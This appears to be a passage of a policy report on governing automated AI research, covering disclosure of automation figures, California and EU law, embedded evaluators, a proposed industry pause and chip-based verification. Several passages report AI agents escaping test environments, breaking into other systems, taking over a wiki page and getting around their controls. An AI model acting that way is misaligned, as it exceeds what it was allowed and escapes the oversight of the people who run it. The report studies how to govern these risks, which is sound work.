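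OpenAI's competitors are unlikely to wait for it. In Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls recursive self-improvement, in the broadest sense, "a present phenomenon". Mowshowitz interprets METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace as putting the company several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence.

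*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists four newer companies, Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, among those working on self-improving AI. It also describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One former employee's opinion doesn't establish either company's motives. But OpenAI believes that a company has to automate research to stay at the frontier, and Anthropic's policy allows it to keep going in a close race with a less careful competitor.

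Competition affects some limits more than others. Testing models before internal use and keeping agents out of sensitive systems protect a company from its own mistakes, so it has good reason to keep both limits even if nobody else does. An agent that damages research infrastructure can delay work more than the safeguards would. Kahn reports that Pachocki predicts a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly hold back AI progress in general. Slowing down may be in a company's own interest if it can't trust its agents.

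This incentive weakens when the danger falls mainly on other people. A company whose agents work reliably gains from faster research even if governments and hospitals can't keep up with the results. If it leaves chips unused, it bears the full cost, while competitors share the benefit of a safer industry. A company is therefore least likely to keep limits that mainly protect other people for months on its own, especially if it has promised an automated researcher by a certain date.

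Secrecy makes restraint even harder, because a company can't easily tell whether its competitors are holding back too. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, covered an October report that gave "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI. Kahn notes evidence that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which another swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page. A competitor deciding whether to extend its own pause would therefore have little reason to rely on a rival's announcement alone.

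Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Short pauses after an incident could plausibly become common, since stopping also helps the company repair its systems. A pause long enough to slow the feedback loop would probably have to cover all of a company's research compute, and few companies would accept that unless their competitors agreed to a pause that each could verify.

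## Disclosure, outside checks and an agreed slowdown

A company is unlikely to hold back its research for long if it can't tell what its rivals are doing. The mildest remedy is for every company to publish how much of its research AI does. Outsiders could also check those figures, and the leading developers could agree to slow down together. By early December 2026, California and the European Union required some reporting that touched on internal use of AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access by invitation. Several chief executives supported a joint slowdown, but it remained a proposal.

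### Publishing how much of the research AI does

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It plans to keep publishing its own figures even without such a rule, but says it must also protect security and trade secrets. A member of the OpenAI team that produced the figures argued on the forum LessWrong that unless companies publish such figures, only a few of them will see self-improvement happening, and asked other developers to publish too.

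Anthropic did so later that month. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It is the source of the figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research. According to Huamani and Ortutay, Anthropic encouraged competitors to share similar figures but didn't say how close it was to full automation.

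The two companies' figures don't show which has automated more, because OpenAI counts the hours its agents run, while Anthropic estimates the share of work that Claude leads. They also define the goal differently. Huamani and Ortutay report that some companies call any contribution by AI to model improvement "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. A legal requirement could impose common definitions, which would probably be its main advantage over voluntary publication.

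The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also wants better evidence, and it wrote its November 2026 primer partly to explain what information would help governments and the public keep track. AISI shares the concern that AI could advance faster than anyone can test it.

On this reasoning, a government needs to know about a model well before its release. Public test scores don't provide the details that would help, which include when the company began using the model in research, how much research compute its agents consume, and how soon the next model is likely to follow. They also don't include reports of agents getting around their controls, which would show whether people were still in charge of the process.

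More data might not end the argument about the feedback loop. Toner and colleagues warn that people with different assumptions about how research works can read the same evidence differently. If Claude's share of the work rose from 26% to 60%, believers in a strong loop would see rapid automation, while skeptics would say that the other 40% limits progress. Toner and colleagues still think better indicators would be valuable. The figures would be more useful if companies also reported whether new models were arriving faster.

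Publication could also do harm. The OpenAI team member asked readers which graphs had done more good than harm. Evidence that agents greatly speed up research, for example, may encourage competitors to buy more of them. A confidential report to a government would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust officials to act on it.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed mandatory disclosure in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October that the group's framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

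### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. These companies must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the plans must address the danger that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The state doesn't have to release these summaries to the public.

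The law defines a catastrophic risk by the harm it could cause, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. A model might do this by helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The definition doesn't include faster AI research. A company whose models had doubled its pace of progress could therefore comply without reporting the speed-up, unless it concluded that the speed-up made such an incident more likely.

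The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 training calculations, which can be long before release. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how to meet the law's requirements. The code comes closer to addressing automated research than SB 53 does, because it names AI that improves itself or builds other AI models as a possible cause of losing control.

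But the EU law mainly covers products. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that a model a company uses only for internal processes may fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. The reach of these exceptions now matters in practice, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a company could run a feedback loop on unreleased models for months before most of its obligations began.

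Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules that do apply. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither law puts an independent expert inside a company to check whether its reports are complete. Anthropic has invited some in. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), said that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

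In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement explicitly covers AI research automation. When Anthropic proposed its three measurements in September, it said embedded evaluators would monitor such figures, verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's assessors will examine research automation only if the scope they agreed with the company includes it.

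Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. The two teams may do similar daily work, but a bank can't send its examiners away, and their regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and can't overrule the company's decisions.

Publication can still have an effect, since the public learned from METR's earlier reviews how close Anthropic's private estimate was to a doubling. But METR's later assessment was heavily redacted, which showed the weakness of such arrangements. The new access will be a clear improvement if outsiders can follow METR's reasoning next time.

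Having METR at both companies could also help, because it might notice if one counts an agent's work more generously than the other or has weaker monitoring. Both contracts would have to allow such comparisons, and companies that guard their research closely may resist that. If governments and the public come to rely on one small nonprofit for most of what they know about this research, its mistakes will be hard to catch.

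*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, observes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute plans to work with companies to develop technical practices that could later become the basis of formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

### The White House Accord

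President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its commitments are voluntary. The title is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors a month before they need to know exactly what the auditors will check.

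None of the commitments Reuters describes is specifically about automating AI research. The January standards could still cover it, for example by requiring companies to record which decisions AI agents make during training. If the standards concentrate on released products, a company could pass its audit without anyone examining its fastest-changing work.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whether it covers AI research automation |
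|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only where internal use creates a catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | In force | Partly, through a voluntary code |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Voluntary | Yes |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Voluntary | Depends on the agreed scope |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Not singled out in the reported commitments |
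| Required public tracking of self-improvement | Proposed | Yes |
| Joint slowdown | Proposed | Depends on the terms |

### Anthropic's conditional pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did so. That is a prediction about its own behavior, not a promise. It also assumes there are systems for checking compliance, which don't yet exist but which Anthropic said it would help develop. Jack Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that the company wanted to explain recursive self-improvement to lawmakers before they started hearing about it from others.

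Support for slowing down grew quickly after that. In a July letter, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On September 6, Sloan (2026) wrote in *Pacing consensus* that it was "striking" that people at the top of the industry were beginning to agree, and quoted Pachocki's call for governments to make international coordination a top priority.

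Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the day as a break with years of feuding.

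Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than agreeing on its terms. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models. They may still have followed their own advice, since a company can slow its research and still release a model it has nearly finished. But without agreed terms, outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed down.

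### What the parties would have to agree on

Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. A pause by American companies alone would leave developers in China free to continue and perhaps take the lead.

The parties would also have to decide what must stop. Large training runs are the obvious choice because they use the most chips in one place. An agreement to slow the feedback loop would also have to limit research compute, because the loop depends on experiments and on agents that write code as well. OpenAI's summer restrictions showed how readily researchers move chips to other work. If large runs stopped for a year while companies continued to quadruple their compute and make their methods three times as efficient, the first run after the pause could use twelve times as much effective compute as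 the last one before it. Better models would arrive later, but in a single jump, which is bad for anyone who needs time to adapt.

Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it. One possible trigger is a measured doubling in the pace of progress, but estimates vary so much that a company wanting to continue could always choose a low one. Parties could instead agree on events that are easier to recognize, such as an agent escaping into outside systems, or on a date. A date is the least ambiguous trigger, though it might come too early or too late.

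Deciding when to end a pause is at least as difficult. A pause that ended after six months regardless of what researchers had learned might achieve little, while one that ended only when developers could show that their models were safe might last for years, because there is no accepted test of safety. A sensible compromise would be a fixed period that the parties could extend if developers failed specific tests, such as detecting misbehavior planted in a model.

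Someone would have to judge whether a trigger had been met, whether a company had cheated and whether the pause could end. Companies are poor judges of their own compliance, and governments may favor companies from their own countries. An international body would be more neutral, but it would need expert staff and access to closely guarded technology. In its statement, Anthropic asks who should make these judgments but does not answer.

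### Proving that nobody trains in secret

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that rivals can check each other's compliance with limits on a complex technology. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors visited bases and kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country.

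The treaty banned an entire class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. A complete ban on training above a certain size would share some of that simplicity, but under a speed limit inspectors would find busy chips in every data center and have to work out what each was doing, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Anthropic acknowledges that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It adds that arms-control systems took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long".

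The treaty's end also shows that even good evidence of cheating may achieve little if no one can settle the dispute or impose a penalty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The treaty's commission for resolving disputes consisted of the parties themselves and had no power to rule against either. The United States withdrew in 2019.

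Researchers have proposed ways to adapt inspection to computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one in detail. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a full record of every large training run, including the data and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the declared runs to see whether the fingerprints matched. Any fingerprint that didn't fit a declared run would need an explanation.

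Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. If a company used 5% of its chips for secret training, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one of them. Sampling works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit also proposes tracking advanced chips from the factory onward. This is feasible because very few companies can make them.

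A large computing site would be hard to hide. If each chip used about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts, as much as roughly 120,000 American homes. A site with 5,000 chips would need only 7.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data center. It would be too small for a frontier training run but large enough for many experiments. A ban on giant training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a limit on automated research, but it would also do less to slow the feedback loop.

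*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people such as whistleblowers. A country that defeated one method could still be caught by another. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker, so a treaty signed now would have to rely mainly on inspections, chip records, intelligence services and insiders. These might catch a very large violation, but probably not a small research program.

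### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a slowdown is that less careful rivals would catch up. Even when calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Supporters can reply that this is an argument for including those countries in the agreement and checking that they comply. They can also point out that slowing down differs from stopping, since a company with a one-year lead could use some of that time for safety work and still be ahead. How much time it could safely use depends on the size of its lead, which is hard to know when every developer keeps its best models private.

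Critics also fear the opposite, that a slowdown would lock in today's leaders. The two problems can't both occur under the same rule. If every developer could gain only seven points a year, a company seven points behind would stay seven points behind. If the limit applied only at the frontier, smaller companies could catch up with the leaders but not pass them. That would protect competition better, but more companies would have models at the most dangerous level, and each would need inspection.

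Slowing down would also delay benefits. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls "pacing" a vague term that could describe many policies, and cautions against treating the choice lightly when advanced AI could bring new cures and economic growth. It also warns that disruption could provoke poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, replies that progress would still seem fast. That is plausible, because if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, halving it would return the company to its pace in 2024 and most of 2025.

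Four days after the call for a slowdown, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the technology industry was divided over it. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The companies proposing limits could also benefit from them, which is one reason for suspicion. Slower development would save money on chips and give the leading companies longer to profit from their existing models. Warnings about AI's power also advertise it, which was useful to Anthropic shortly before it sold shares to the public.

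These motives don't make the warnings wrong, but they are a good reason not to let the companies write the rules alone. The companies' employees addressed their July letter to the US government, which would have to be involved anyway because, under US antitrust law, competitors who agree among themselves to limit what they produce risk prosecution, even if they believe the limit makes everyone safer.
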